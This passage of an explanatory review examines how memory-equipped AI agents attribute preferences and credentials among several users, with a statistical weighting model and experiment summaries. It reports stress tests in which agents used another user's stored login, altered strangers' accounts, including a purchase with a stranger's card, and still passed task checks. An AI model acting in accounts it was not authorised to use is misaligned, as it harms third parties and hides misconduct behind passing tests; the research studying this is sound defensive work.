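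VoxPolyMem scored 85.0 out of 100, compared with 61.3 for the best of ten other memory systems. On questions about speakers and addressees, it scored 87.5 and the best of the others scored 61.3, even though the others received the correct speaker labels and VoxPolyMem had to recognise the voices. Correct labels evidently aren't enough if a memory system doesn't store them in a searchable form.

One ablation comes closer to isolating the value of such fields. The researchers removed the links recording who spoke to whom, and the ability to filter by them, but kept the speakers' identities. The score fell from 84.0 to 78.6 in a version without the final training step.

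The system assigned 97.7% of the synthetic utterances to the right speaker, but only 87.9% of those from AMI, a collection of recorded meetings. The AMI test was still easier than a live meeting, because the researchers supplied the start and end of each utterance and left out overlapping speech. If a misassigned utterance is "I never use annotations", the agent may store a colleague's preference under Bob's name, and nothing in the recorded speaker, subject and date would reveal the error. An application could reduce this risk by storing the match score with the note and asking Bob before relying on a weak match.

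### Synthetic conversations and real team chats

Models wrote the conversations in all four benchmarks. One big advantage is that the researchers know the right answers. SocialMemBench records the speaker, the subject and the exact words for each planted fact. Real chats don't come with such records, and adding them afterwards would require people to agree on what a colleague meant.

Synthetic chats are good for comparing designs because a memory system that discards the speaker's name from an invented message will probably do the same with a real one. The compliance officer example is convincing because readers can see the step at which each system lost her request.

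These studies are much less useful for estimating how often an agent will make mistakes in a particular team. Owolabi planted two to four difficult facts in every session, and Yang and colleagues selected questions on which retrieval had failed. Both choices make errors more common than they would be in ordinary work.

Other features may make the synthetic task too easy. GroupMemBench gives every participant a different combination of tone and style, whereas programmers who have worked together for years may write alike. Real teams also use nicknames, share accounts, continue lunch conversations in the chat, and reply with a thumbs-up. An agent may be unable to tell whether a thumbs-up means "I agree" or "I've seen this".

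Yang and colleagues compared their synthetic conversations with a month of their own group chats and found them similar on most measures, such as naturalness and coherence. But GPT-5 wrote the synthetic messages and also gave the scores, and it didn't assess how hard it was to tell who meant what. The researchers also didn't test the memory systems on the real chats. The speech results are the only direct comparison between synthetic and real data in these studies, and the error rate in that comparison rose from 2.3% to 12.1%.

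A team can get a better estimate of its own agent's error rate by drawing fifty notes at random from the agent's memory, showing each one to the person named as its speaker or subject, and asking, "Did you say this?" or "Is this true of you?" If ten of the fifty are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 11% and 33%, which is precise enough for the team to decide whether the agent should act on such notes without asking.

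## How much should evidence from other people count?

Even if every memory is attributed to the right person, an agent working for Bob has to decide how much weight to give a colleague's evidence. Suppose Carol wrote in the team chat in July, "Nobody should add columns to the export without telling Finance." In September Bob is the current user, so his agent shouldn't treat Carol's message as an order. But the message suggests that Finance depends on the file's layout, and Bob would want to know that before the agent changes it, because the change might break Finance's reports.

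### Information without authority

Authority is the right to direct the agent. Evidential value is how much an item should change what the agent believes. A trainee who has run the export tests knows more about them than a manager who hasn't. Several notes can also add up to strong evidence without adding up to permission. If ten notes record that colleagues pushed straight to the main branch, the team probably tolerates it, but the notes don't give Bob's agent permission to do the same. And if Bob overrules Carol and tells the agent to add a column, she may still be right that it will break Finance's reports.

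OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information. But users can delegate authority to such text, sometimes implicitly. When someone asks a coding assistant to build a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to act in line with the project's AGENTS and README files and with relevant code comments. If Carol had put her rule in a comment at the top of the export module, Bob's request would probably have given the rule some authority.

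How far the model should trust such text depends on where it came from and how much the user is likely to know about it. OpenAI ranks an AGENTS.md file in the current folder above a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves no trust at all. The model then has four options:

- ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task
- follow instructions that are clearly intended and low in risk
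- ask about instructions that may be intended but could have serious side effects
- in other cases, make a best guess and state the assumption prominently

If the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should lean towards asking before it does anything costly.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The commentator thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the ranking of instructions is "fundamentally unchanged", but that there are several new pages on context and memory. In one example, a user orders pad thai, and the model has access to an old order confirmation email in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. The model should bring up the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. It should not ignore the email or silently pass the allergy on to a new restaurant. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026)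 describes a milder case, in which the model helps someone compare job offers. It may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully meet these aims, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Claude's constitution likewise treats instructions in documents and tool results as information. Anthropic applies the same rule to results from subagents, which are copies of Claude to which it has delegated part of a task. How much Claude should believe an input is a separate question that depends on how reliable the source is. Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of an unreliable website. Anthropic also distinguishes people whose instructions count from people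 whose interests count, so Claude should care about the effect on Carol's work even when she can't instruct it.

Even good evidence of what Bob would want is not a decision by Bob. Thezvi quotes OpenAI warning the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made. Some behaviour also needs an explicit request, however strong the evidence of what the user wants. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, users who have told ChatGPT that they are committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they ask for a partisan view.

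These rules settle most questions about who can direct an agent. They mostly leave the model to judge how well Alice's habits predict Bob's. A small statistical model makes that judgement easier to examine.

### A model of shared preferences

Put each programmer's liking for type annotations on a scale where 0 is typical of programmers in general and higher numbers mean a stronger liking. Person *i*'s preference is the sum of two parts:

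preference of *i* = group mean + personal deviation of *i*

The group mean has variance *s*² across teams, and the personal deviations have variance *t*² within a team. The agent sees only observations of a preference, such as a function or a remark, each of which equals the preference plus noise with variance *v*.

Suppose the agent has a single observation and wants to estimate Bob's preference. The best weight for it is its covariance with Bob's preference divided by its own variance. An observation of Bob shares both parts with his preference, but an observation of Alice shares only the group mean:

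weight of Bob's observation alone = (*s*² + *t*²) / (*s*² + *t*² + *v*)

weight of Alice's observation alone = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*² + *v*)

Taken alone, Alice's observation should therefore get *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²) of the weight that Bob's would get. This fraction is the share of the variation in preferences that comes from differences between teams. It is close to 1 when teammates nearly always agree and close to 0 when they differ as much as strangers do.

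With one observation from each, the two weights have to allow for the overlap. Let *a* be the weight on Bob's observation and *b* the weight on Alice's. They are best when the remaining error is uncorrelated with either observation, which requires

*a*(*s*² + *t*² + *v*) + *b* *s*² = *s*² + *t*²

*a* *s*² + *b*(*s*² + *t*² + *v*) = *s*²

Take *s*² + *t*² = 10 and *v* = 2. For a shared convention with *s*² = 9, the equations become 12*a* + 9*b* = 10 and 9*a* + 12*b* = 9, so *a* = 39/63 and *b* = 18/63. For a personal taste with *s*² = 1, they become 12*a* + *b* = 10 and *a* + 12*b* = 1, so *a* = 119/143 and *b* = 2/143.

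| | Shared convention (*s*² = 9) | Personal taste (*s*² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's observation, if the agent has nothing from Bob | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Bob's observation, if the agent has both | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Alice's observation, if the agent has both | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Any remaining weight goes to the starting value of 0. If Bob's observation is +4 and Alice's is −4, the estimate for Bob is +1.3 when they concern a shared convention and +3.3 when they concern a personal taste. If the agent has only Alice's −4, the estimate is −3.0 for the convention and −0.3 for the taste.

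The weight given to Alice's evidence drops sharply once Bob has expressed a view, even when the evidence is about a convention. Her observation then helps only by correcting the noise in his, and it would get zero weight if his had no noise. A colleague's evidence matters most at the start, when the agent knows little about the current user.

The model assumes that the agent knows the variances, that the noise in each observation is independent, and that Bob resembles all his teammates equally. In a real team, Carol may have taught Bob to program, and her habits would then predict his better than Alice's do. The weights are the best fixed weights for any distribution with these variances, but if preferences aren't roughly bell-shaped, another way of combining the evidence may do better. For example, if every programmer either loves annotations or hates them, an estimate of +1.3 won't match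 anyone's actual preference.

The starting value is also an assumption about people. In its 2025 text, OpenAI tells the model to assume, when it has no other evidence, that a user's goals and preferences resemble those of an average, reasonable person. In the statistical model, the team's evidence moves the estimate from that average towards the team, and Bob's own evidence moves it towards Bob.

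### Why a hundred lines are not a hundred opinions

The repository may contain hundreds of lines by Alice and only a few by Bob. If the agent averages *n* observations of Alice, the noise shrinks but her personal deviation doesn't, so the weight of the average is

*s*² / (*s*² + *t*² + *v*/*n*)

For a personal taste, the weight that Alice's lines deserve when predicting Bob's taste rises from 0.08 with one line to 0.10 with a hundred, and cannot go higher. By then the agent knows almost exactly what Alice likes, but her taste is still a poor guide to Bob's. If a hundred different teammates had written one line each, their deviations would mostly cancel out and the average would deserve a weight of 0.90. An agent that counts lines without checking who wrote them can therefore give Alice's taste nine times the weight it deserves.

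Even as evidence about Alice, a hundred lines count for less than the formula suggests, because their noise isn't independent. She may have decided once to leave out annotations and then copied her own functions. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* describes a similar hypothetical example from Google, in which an assistant sees hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and concludes that he loves golf. He was there for his son, and that one reason explains every photo.

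### When the author is uncertain

The weights above assume that the agent knows whose observation it has. A commit under Bob's name may contain the agent's own work, so the agent may have only a probability *p* that he wrote an item. Suppose it finds a function without annotations and wants to know whether Bob prefers to leave them out. If he wrote the function, it would lack annotations with probability 0.9 if that is his preference and 0.1 if it isn't. If someone else wrote it, assume that the probability is 0.5 either way. The likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which the function should multiply the odds that Bob prefers no annotations, is then

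(0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)) / (0.1*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*))

| Probability that Bob wrote it | Likelihood ratio | Belief that he prefers no annotations, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.58 |

The fraction's numerator and denominator add up to 1, so from even odds the belief is 0.5 + 0.4*p*. The evidence therefore weakens steadily as doubt about the author grows, and there is no threshold of doubt at which the agent should suddenly discard it.

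The 0.5 stands for an author whose habits reveal nothing about Bob. If the other possible author is a teammate with somewhat similar taste, 0.6 and 0.4 might be better figures, and the belief at *p* = 0.2 would rise from 0.58 to 0.66. The probability *p* also has to come from something other than the code's style, such as a session log. If the agent infers that a function is probably Bob's because it lacks annotations, and then uses the function as evidence that he dislikes annotations, it counts the same fact twice.

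Several items can also share the same doubt about authorship. Suppose ten functions came from one session, so either Bob wrote all of them or somebody else did, and the author made a single choice about annotations for the whole session. The ten functions then justify no more belief than one function would, which is a belief of 0.70 at *p* = 0.5. Multiplying together ten likelihood ratios of 2.3, as if the functions were independent, would give a belief above 0.999.

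### Reading preferences from the state of a workspace

Much of an agent's evidence is how people have left things, without any statement of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for learning people's preferences from this kind of evidence. In its main example, a woman asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the fragile vase in the way. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she has been avoiding it and probably wants it unbroken.

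The robot's calculation runs as follows:

1. It considers a possible set of preferences, θ, which assigns a value to features such as the number of broken vases.
2. It works out how likely a person with those preferences would be to take each possible path through the room over the last *T* steps. The person usually chooses the better action, and does so more reliably when the difference is large.
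3. It adds up the probabilities of all the paths that end in the state it now sees, *s*₀. This sum is p(*s*₀ | θ).
4. It adjusts θ to make this probability as high as possible, with some allowance for what was plausible beforehand.

The robot then adds the inferred preferences to its explicit instructions, with a factor that sets the balance between them.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where the robot avoided the vase. When it saw two apples in a basket and had no instructions, it harvested more apples, but two methods that only penalised changes to the surroundings did not. In another test, a toy train moved around a track by itself, and the robot correctly inferred that Alice had no preference about where the train should be.

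The train test depended on the robot knowing how the world behaves without people. Shah and colleagues note that without this knowledge, it is hard to tell whether a person caused something. In a repository, records of origin can supply it. An agent that knows the formatter always produces double quotes can treat them like the train's position, as something that happens regardless of what Alice likes.

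The method also failed to distinguish between preferences that produce the same result. When a battery was missing and the train was running, the robot inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries. Unannotated helpers are ambiguous in the same way because they may reflect taste or custom.

The robot failed in a variant of the vase test where the vase stood far from any route that Alice would sensibly have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot ignored the vase and smashed it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it then avoided the vase. An intact vase, like a passage that Bob left uncorrected, is evidence only if the person had a chance to change it.

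All these tests had a single person in the room, and the method describes that person with a single θ. In a shared repository, this assumption can fail in several ways:

- **The wrong person.** Alice shaped the module, but the agent attributes the result to Bob because he is the one it serves.
- **An invented person.** The agent combines Alice's missing annotations with Carol's long variable names into a taste that neither of them has.
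- **Disagreement that looks like indifference.** If Alice deletes annotations and Carol restores some of them, half the functions end up with annotations. A single person who left that state behind would seem not to care, when both of them do.
- **The wrong period.** Shah and colleagues found that if the robot overestimated how long Alice had been in the room, it still inferred what she wanted to avoid but underestimated her interest in collecting apples. If Bob joined in August and the agent assumes he has been there since March, it will read too much into what he left alone and too little into the few functions he has written.

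Shah and colleagues suggest that a model of several people could give everyone the same "frame conditions", such as not breaking vases, and each person a separate task. The frame conditions act as the group mean, and the separate tasks resemble the personal deviations. The state of a shared workspace is therefore better evidence of what to leave alone than of what to produce. An agent working for Bob has good reason not to rewrite Alice's helpers, but much less reason to conclude that he wants new ones like them. Shah and colleagues also suggest that the robot ask Alice about conflicts between its inferences and its instructions.

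The grid worlds were tiny, and the researchers supplied the features and the rules of the world by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced much of this with learned models. Its algorithm reproduced a skill in a simulated robot after observing one state from an expert performance. That state came from a single policy, so the result doesn't address workspaces that several people have shaped.

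### Facts, tastes, conventions and permissions

For a fact such as the database note, the personal deviation is zero. Alice wrote the module, so her report may be more accurate than Bob's own impression. The agent can also check the fact by running the tests, which makes it less important how much weight each person's evidence gets.

When estimating Bob's personal taste, evidence about Alice's own taste counts for almost nothing once Bob has given any of his own. Her reports about Bob count for more. When Alice reports that Bob wants docstrings, she is the source and he is the subject, so the report is a noisy observation of Bob. Even if its noise variance is 8 instead of 2, it gets a weight of 10/18, or 0.56, compared with 0.08 for an observation of Alice's own taste. The subject of a note therefore affects its value more than the author does. Confusing author and subject also causes problems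 outside programming. According to Hindustan Times, a parent who asks a chatbot about a child's ADHD symptoms may get productivity advice weeks later for attention problems that the chatbot attributes to the parent.

When choosing a convention, the agent should estimate what Bob wants in this file rather than what he likes in general. Alice's code is good evidence of what he wants there. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic includes such wishes under "background desiderata", the implicit standards that people may not think to mention. For example, a user probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language. The existing code is enough evidence of this, even if nobody has written it down.

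An agent shouldn't assign a weight to a permission as it would to evidence. An agent that is 95% sure Bob would agree to a direct push to the main branch still doesn't have permission to make it. It has to find out whether Bob allows the push and whether the team has given him the right to allow it.

### Old evidence and copied evidence

Preferences change, so an observation loses value with age. Suppose the spread of preferences across people stays constant, but the correlation between a person's preference now and a year ago is only 0.5. A year-old observation of Bob should then get half its original weight, 0.42 instead of 0.83. For a shared convention, a fresh observation of Alice gets a weight of 0.75, so the agent should trust it more than Bob's old one. For a personal taste, her fresh observation gets only 0.08, so the agent should still trust Bob's old one more. Always preferring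 the newest note would therefore be a mistake for the personal taste, as would always preferring the user's own notes for the shared convention.

Gradually giving old evidence less weight suits tastes better than facts. Hindustan Times describes someone who told a chatbot about training for a marathon and then tore a knee ligament. The old fact became false in a day, but the chatbot kept planning meals for an athlete. For facts like this, the agent should look for an event that would have changed them, such as a July commit that removed the database from the export tests. A permission ends when the task or role it was given for ends, even if it was given only yesterday.

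Even a recent instruction from the current user may not cover the case at hand. Clubic describes an example from the revised Model Spec in which a user has asked the model to stop impulsive orders of sweets. If the user later orders a chocolate cake, the model should check once and place the order if the user confirms. If the user orders cupcakes for a child's class, the model shouldn't ask, because the instruction doesn't apply to that order.

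Copying also weakens evidence, because each retelling can distort a remark. The agent can reuse the formula for uncertain authorship, with *p* as the chance that the remark survived intact. If Alice's retelling and the agent's note are each 90% likely to be faithful, *p* is 0.81, and the note about Bob's docstrings justifies a belief of 0.82 instead of 0.90. Even 0.82 may be too high, because the formula assumes that a garbled remark reveals nothing, when garbling can also reverse a remark's meaning.

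Counting copies as separate sources can do more damage. If Bob's remark is repeated in Alice's message, a memory entry and a weekly summary, an agent that treats all three as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, will multiply the odds by 729 and become almost certain. A copy adds evidence only if the person who made it had a reason to check the claim. If Carol read the docstring rule, agreed with it and added it to her own instructions, that is new evidence about Carol and the team, but it doesn't confirm what Bob said in January.

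### Excluding, weighting or asking

An agent could ignore colleagues' evidence about preferences. This is easy to implement and audit, and it protects the colleagues' privacy. In the shared-preference model, it also often makes the estimate only slightly less accurate. The table gives the average squared error of the estimate for Bob, using the same variances as before.

| Evidence the agent uses | Shared convention | Personal taste |
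|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| One observation of Alice | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| One observation of Bob | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.7 |

For a personal taste, Alice's observation reduces the error by less than 1%. If the agent mistakes a personal taste for a shared convention and gives her observation a weight of 0.75, the error rises to 15.3, which is worse than having no evidence. Hu and colleagues followed this reasoning when they shared procedures between users and kept preferences private.

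Exclusion does much worse with conventions. When Bob is new, ignoring Alice's observation leaves an error of 10.0 when 3.3 was possible. The agent also still relies on other people's preferences, because without evidence from the team it falls back on its idea of an average programmer, which comes from strangers' code in its training data. Bob's teammates will usually be a better guide to this repository than those strangers. A strict rule therefore needs an exception for conventions, and deciding what counts as a convention requires some of the judgement the rule was meant to avoid.

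Graded weights handle the cases in between, but nobody knows the variances. A team of three provides little data for estimating them, and figures such as 0.29 look more precise than they are. Current assistants may also be bad at weighting evidence. Hindustan Times reports that Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer, wanted a chatbot to leave his wife out of a travel plan, so he told it that they had separated. It then brought up the divorce when he asked about his schedule and when he complained about work. The fact was accurate, recent and about the right person, but the chatbot gave it far too much weight.

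Rough weights can be good enough. In the shared-preference model, using a single observation of Alice reduces the error as long as its weight is less than twice the ideal. An agent that is unsure should choose a lower weight, because only overweighting can make the estimate worse than ignoring her. The main lessons require no calculation. The agent should treat one author's lines as one opinion, let the user's own evidence dominate, and give colleagues more weight on matters where they have usually agreed. To judge that agreement, it can look at past choices that several people made freely, leaving out anything a formatter decided.

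Asking Bob avoids most of this uncertainty. It produces a fresh observation of the right person and leaves the decision to him. It is worthwhile when the expected cost of a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the question:

(1 − *q*) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Here *q* is the chance that the agent's best guess is right. Suppose a wrong guess about annotations takes Bob five minutes to correct and answering a question takes him one minute. If *q* is below 0.8, the agent should ask. With the earlier figures for uncertain authorship, it should ask unless there is at least a 75% chance that Bob wrote the function it is relying on. Even a small chance of serious harm, as with the peanut allergy, justifies a question that takes seconds.

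Asking questions has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. OpenAI's 2025 text discourages trivial clarifying questions and warns that if users have to confirm too many small things, they may start confirming everything automatically. The agent would then record approvals that Bob never thought about. Some jobs also run overnight, when nobody is available to ask, and Bob may have no opinion until he sees the result. In those cases, the agent can make a reversible choice and state its assumption, as in the job-offer example. It can also avoid repeating a question by storing the answer with Bob as the subject and the module as the scope.

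For the spreadsheet export, the agent can start the database without asking, because Alice's note is a fact that it can test. It can tell Bob about Finance before adding a column, and it shouldn't push to the main branch on the basis of the April note. Annotations are the hardest to decide, because Bob's August note supports adding them but the module's custom is to leave them out. The agent could settle this by asking, "The other helpers in this file have no type annotations. Do you want them in the new ones?"

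## Do agents use authorship labels correctly?

An authorship label is text or metadata that names an item's author or subject and is shown to the model with the item. A label such as "Alice, inferred, April" on a note helps Bob only if it changes how the model treats the note. In experiments, agents almost stopped using the wrong account when stored logins named their owner. But some agents copied another person's preference even though a label named its source and the prompt told them not to.

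### From a login in the prompt to a changed account

When So and colleagues pooled the logins of AppWorld's users, the retrieved notes usually included someone else's. The researchers also measured what happened next, by separating three events:

- exposure, when the prompt contains another user's login
- behaviour, when the agent acts in that user's account
- state change, when that user's account is different afterwards

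Every call to an app carries a token that identifies the account in use, so the researchers could see whose account the agent was in. They also compared the other user's account before and after each run. In AppWorld an agent can't enter the account without the exposed login, and the account doesn't change unless the agent enters it. The chance of damage is therefore a product:

P(changed) = P(exposed) × P(used | exposed) × P(changed | used)

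The last factor understates the harm, because an agent that only reads someone's email leaves no trace in the account.

Exposure poorly predicted the other two events. Across 54 ways of writing and retrieving the notes, it affected 28.9% to 99.6% of the apps that tasks required, and only giving each user a separate store eliminated it. But DeepSeek Flash used another person's login in none of 60 tasks when the retrieved notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they were worded as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did not do so in any of 30 tasks with the second wording.

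The researchers then built a stress test to find out when agents do use another user's login. The memory held the user's own logins for several apps, but for one app the task needed, the researchers substituted another user's working login. They headed the list "Credentials recorded in my previous sessions" and added that the agent could log in with them directly. The only clue was a username that didn't match the person making the request. Seven agents each used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs (80–94%) and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15. DeepSeek used the wrong login in 31 runs and changed the account in 10, or 29% of all 35 runs.

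Checking whether the agent finished the task doesn't reveal this problem. In 29 runs, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account. In one, DeepSeek bought a pair of earbuds with a stranger's saved card, had them sent to her address and passed all nine tests. The agents also seldom checked whose account they had entered. In an earlier set of tasks, DeepSeek opened the profile after 12 of 98 such logins and Sonnet after 5 of 116.

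### What happened when the login had a name on it

So and colleagues kept the wrong login the same and varied the text around it. In the table, "list" means the format above, and "sentence" means a line such as "Earlier session: logged into Gmail", followed by the username and password. The named version begins "Earlier session for Norman Smith". Each figure is the number of runs, out of 35, in which the agent used the wrong account.

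| Wording | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List, no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| List, owner in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| The same, plus a caution | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Sentence, no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Sentence, owner named | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

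The last two rows differ only in the names. Together with an earlier set of tasks, they give 305 pairs of runs, in which adding names cut misuse from 92 runs to 1. Four models account for nearly all of that drop, because GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Grok rarely acted on the sentence even without a name.

A tag at the end of the line was much less reliable. It stopped Grok completely but hardly affected Sonnet or gpt-oss-120b. In one task, a user named Denise asked Sonnet to star her coworkers' email threads. When the memory contained Norman's Gmail login with a tag at the end naming him as the owner, Sonnet logged in as Norman and edited 54 of his threads. When the sentence began with Norman's name instead, Sonnet tried Denise's username with Norman's password, got an error and then looked up Denise's password. This was a better outcome, but Sonnet had still sent Norman's password to the service.

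The caution in the third row warned that earlier sessions were sometimes for other users. A general rule reduced misuse less than putting a name beside the login. When the researchers told agents to use a stored login only if it belonged to the requester, but left names off the list, misuse fell from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek, from 28 to 18 for GPT-5.4 and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet.

Agents also trusted wrong authorship labels. When every sentence wrongly named the requester as the owner, DeepSeek and Sonnet used the other person's login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs. When the name was at the front of each list entry, they did so in 32 and 30. A correct label can also help an agent act on a false claim of permission, because it identifies the account but doesn't verify the permission. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user claimed permission to manage the named person's account,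 the two agents acted in that account in 9 and 8 of 10 runs. Neither did so without that sentence.

When memory held only the user's own correct logins, agents completed fewer tasks with the named sentences than with no memory. DeepSeek completed 25 of 35 tasks instead of 30, Sonnet 15 instead of 19, and GPT-5.4 17 instead of 20. The agents seemed to trust this format less, since they looked up the password again in 14 to 26 runs, compared with 9 for the tagged list. The names probably weren't the reason, because agents looked up passwords about as often with unnamed sentences. DeepSeek and Sonnet each looked up the password in only 10 runs when the owner's name was at the front of a list entry, so a team can probably include the name this way without making agents trust the memory less.

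These results all come from one simulated environment, mostly with notes written from templates. So and colleagues also chose their main comparison after collecting most of the data, although a repeat gave the same result (8 runs against 0 for DeepSeek, 14 against 0 for Sonnet). When a language model wrote the notes, neither agent used another person's login in 60 tasks, with or without instructions to state the owner. The stress test shows that a name can change what an agent does in a bad situation, but it doesn't measure how often that situation arises.

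### Shared procedures and labelled preferences

A preference is a harder case than a login, because a colleague's taste may look like a reasonable guess at the user's own. In ShareMem, Hu and colleagues' system, the model does not have to make that judgement, because the program limits every preference search to the current user's own store. To share procedures, a model first extracts them from each user's sessions, replacing personal values with blanks, and a second step merges them into a shared pool.

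The researchers also tested ShareMem on two benchmarks besides the coding benchmark MemoryCode. On Mind2Web, which tests website navigation, ShareMem raised the share of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points compared with using only each user's own memory. The users in that test had no experience with the site. When the researchers redistributed the same training examples so that nearly every user had some experience with it, the gain disappeared. Shared procedures therefore seem most useful to newcomers. On VitaBench 2.0, where agents order food and book travel for 56 simulated users, ShareMem raised the share of tasks completed by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points compared with using only each user's own memory.

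In the variant that also retrieved other people's preferences, labelled by source, the prompt described the current user's preferences as authoritative and everyone else's as weak hints. On VitaBench, it also told the agent not to copy other people's exact values. ShareMem still completed 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points more VitaBench tasks on average than this variant, although the variant was slightly ahead on a few measures of repeated success.

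When the researchers stopped reserving seven of the ten retrieval slots for the current user, on average fewer than two of the ten retrieved preferences belonged to that user, and scores fell. Labeling the retrieved preferences doesn't help the agent use ones that are missing from the prompt.

### How often did agents ignore the labels?

The researchers audited the labelled pool's failures to separate ignored labels from other problems. They used a language model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to check every failed output whose prompt had contained other users' preferences. It looked for cases where the output used a specific value from another person's preference, nothing in the user's own preferences supported that value, and using it broke a requirement that the output had failed. After further checks, the same model judged each candidate three more times without seeing its earlier verdict.

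| | VitaBench 2.0 | MemoryCode |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with other users' preferences in the prompt | 6,809 | 4,904 |
| Flagged for repeat judgement | 307 | 374 |
| Confirmed all three times | 235 (3.5%) | 166 (3.4%) |
| Confirmed at least twice | 274 (4.0%) | 271 (5.5%) |

The percentages are shares of failures, so they aren't the chance that an agent will misuse a colleague's preference in a given task. For VitaBench, the 235 cases are 2.5% of the four models' 9,252 attempts. For MemoryCode, shares of failures and shares of attempts are almost the same, since there were 4,904 failures in 4,912 attempts. Presumably, breaking one coding rule was enough to count as a failure.

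Misuse rates also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. On MemoryCode, Gemma 4 had confirmed misuse in 131 of 1,226 failures (10.7%), while DeepSeek v4-flash had it in 4 of 1,224 (0.3%). If two of three votes are enough to confirm misuse, Gemma's rate rises to 17.1%.

The choice of Qwen as judge makes these figures less certain. Asking one model three times catches random mistakes, but not a mistake it makes every time, and Qwen was also one of the four models under audit. Nobody measured how many cases the first screening missed. The audit also couldn't count cases where an agent copied a colleague's preference and happened to be right. The figures are evidence that agents do ignore clear labels, but they give only a rough idea of how often.

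In one confirmed case, a user ordered a milk tea without specifying the temperature. The user's own memory specified extra ice, but the Qwen agent ordered the drink hot, as another user had once done, and attributed the choice to the current user's earlier preference. That explanation would make the mistake harder for the user to understand, and if an application stored the order as the user's choice, later sessions would retrieve false evidence labeled with that user's name. In a coding case, DeepSeek named a function "fn_gcd_chx" because another user wanted "chx" in every name, although the current user's rule required names to end in "_y".

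### Preferences hidden in reused code

Labeling a preference with its author doesn't help once the preference is built into code that an agent reuses. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that reuse earlier work for new users. One agent answers questions about hospital records and stores each question with the code that answered it. In one test, a user asks for the five most frequent lab tests and wants microbiology cultures included for a dashboard. A later user asks for the five most frequent tests without mentioning cultures. The agent reuses the code and includes cultures in the list.

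The researchers wrote 34 such conventions for two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace. Each was reasonable for the person who asked for it, and specified a special meaning for a term, a way of processing the result (such as rounding), or a way of doing the work. The agent, running on GPT-4o, then attempted related tasks for other users. It could complete these tasks correctly without the shared memory. Earlier users' conventions changed the outcome in 59.6% and 70.7% of runs on the two databases and 57.4% on Slack.

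These rates are high partly because the researchers chose conventions that would cause errors and wrote similar questions so that the agent would retrieve the relevant entry. GPT-4o is also an old model. But none of the users did anything wrong, and the mistakes were often invisible. On eICU, one of the two databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers rather than error messages.

Yang, Li and colleagues tried to remove the conventions before storage. A language model rewrote each interaction to leave out personal instructions, or stored nothing if it couldn't do so safely. The table shows the percentage of runs affected before and after this cleaning.

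| What carried over | MIMIC-III database | eICU database | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a term | 59 → 28 | 89 → 63 | 83 → 0 |
| Processing of the result | 69 → 47 | 67 → 7 | 20 → 7 |
| Way of doing the work | 44 → 41 | 64 → 50 | 67 → 7 |

Cleaning worked well on Slack, where the shared memory contained only conversation. It worked less well on the databases because the model cleaned the question but not the code. For example, one user wanted only the size of a change in a patient's respiration, so the agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. Cleaning removed this request from the stored question but left the code unchanged, so the next user got 26 instead of the correct answer, −1.

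The paper suggests tagging shared work with its user, task and scope, but doesn't test this. A tag such as "written for Alice" would probably not be enough, since the agent would still have to work out which lines reflect her request. Keeping the original request beside the code would show the agent what to look for. The paper also suggests storing a clean description of the task and writing new code each time, which avoids the problem but repeats the work.

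### Several people in one conversation

Labels also have to identify speakers when several people give instructions at once. Most chat interfaces have only one "user" role, so an application has to put everyone's messages under that role and write the names in the text. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models this way. They wrote the names in three formats: "Alice says", "Alice:" and XML tags around the message. In tests where the agent guarded confidential information, the format made little difference compared with the choice of model.

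Agents had more trouble keeping track of several people than reading their names. In one test, agents had to find a meeting time for a group. When a single organiser answered for everyone, using the same calendars, four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from negotiating with one simulated person instead of several.

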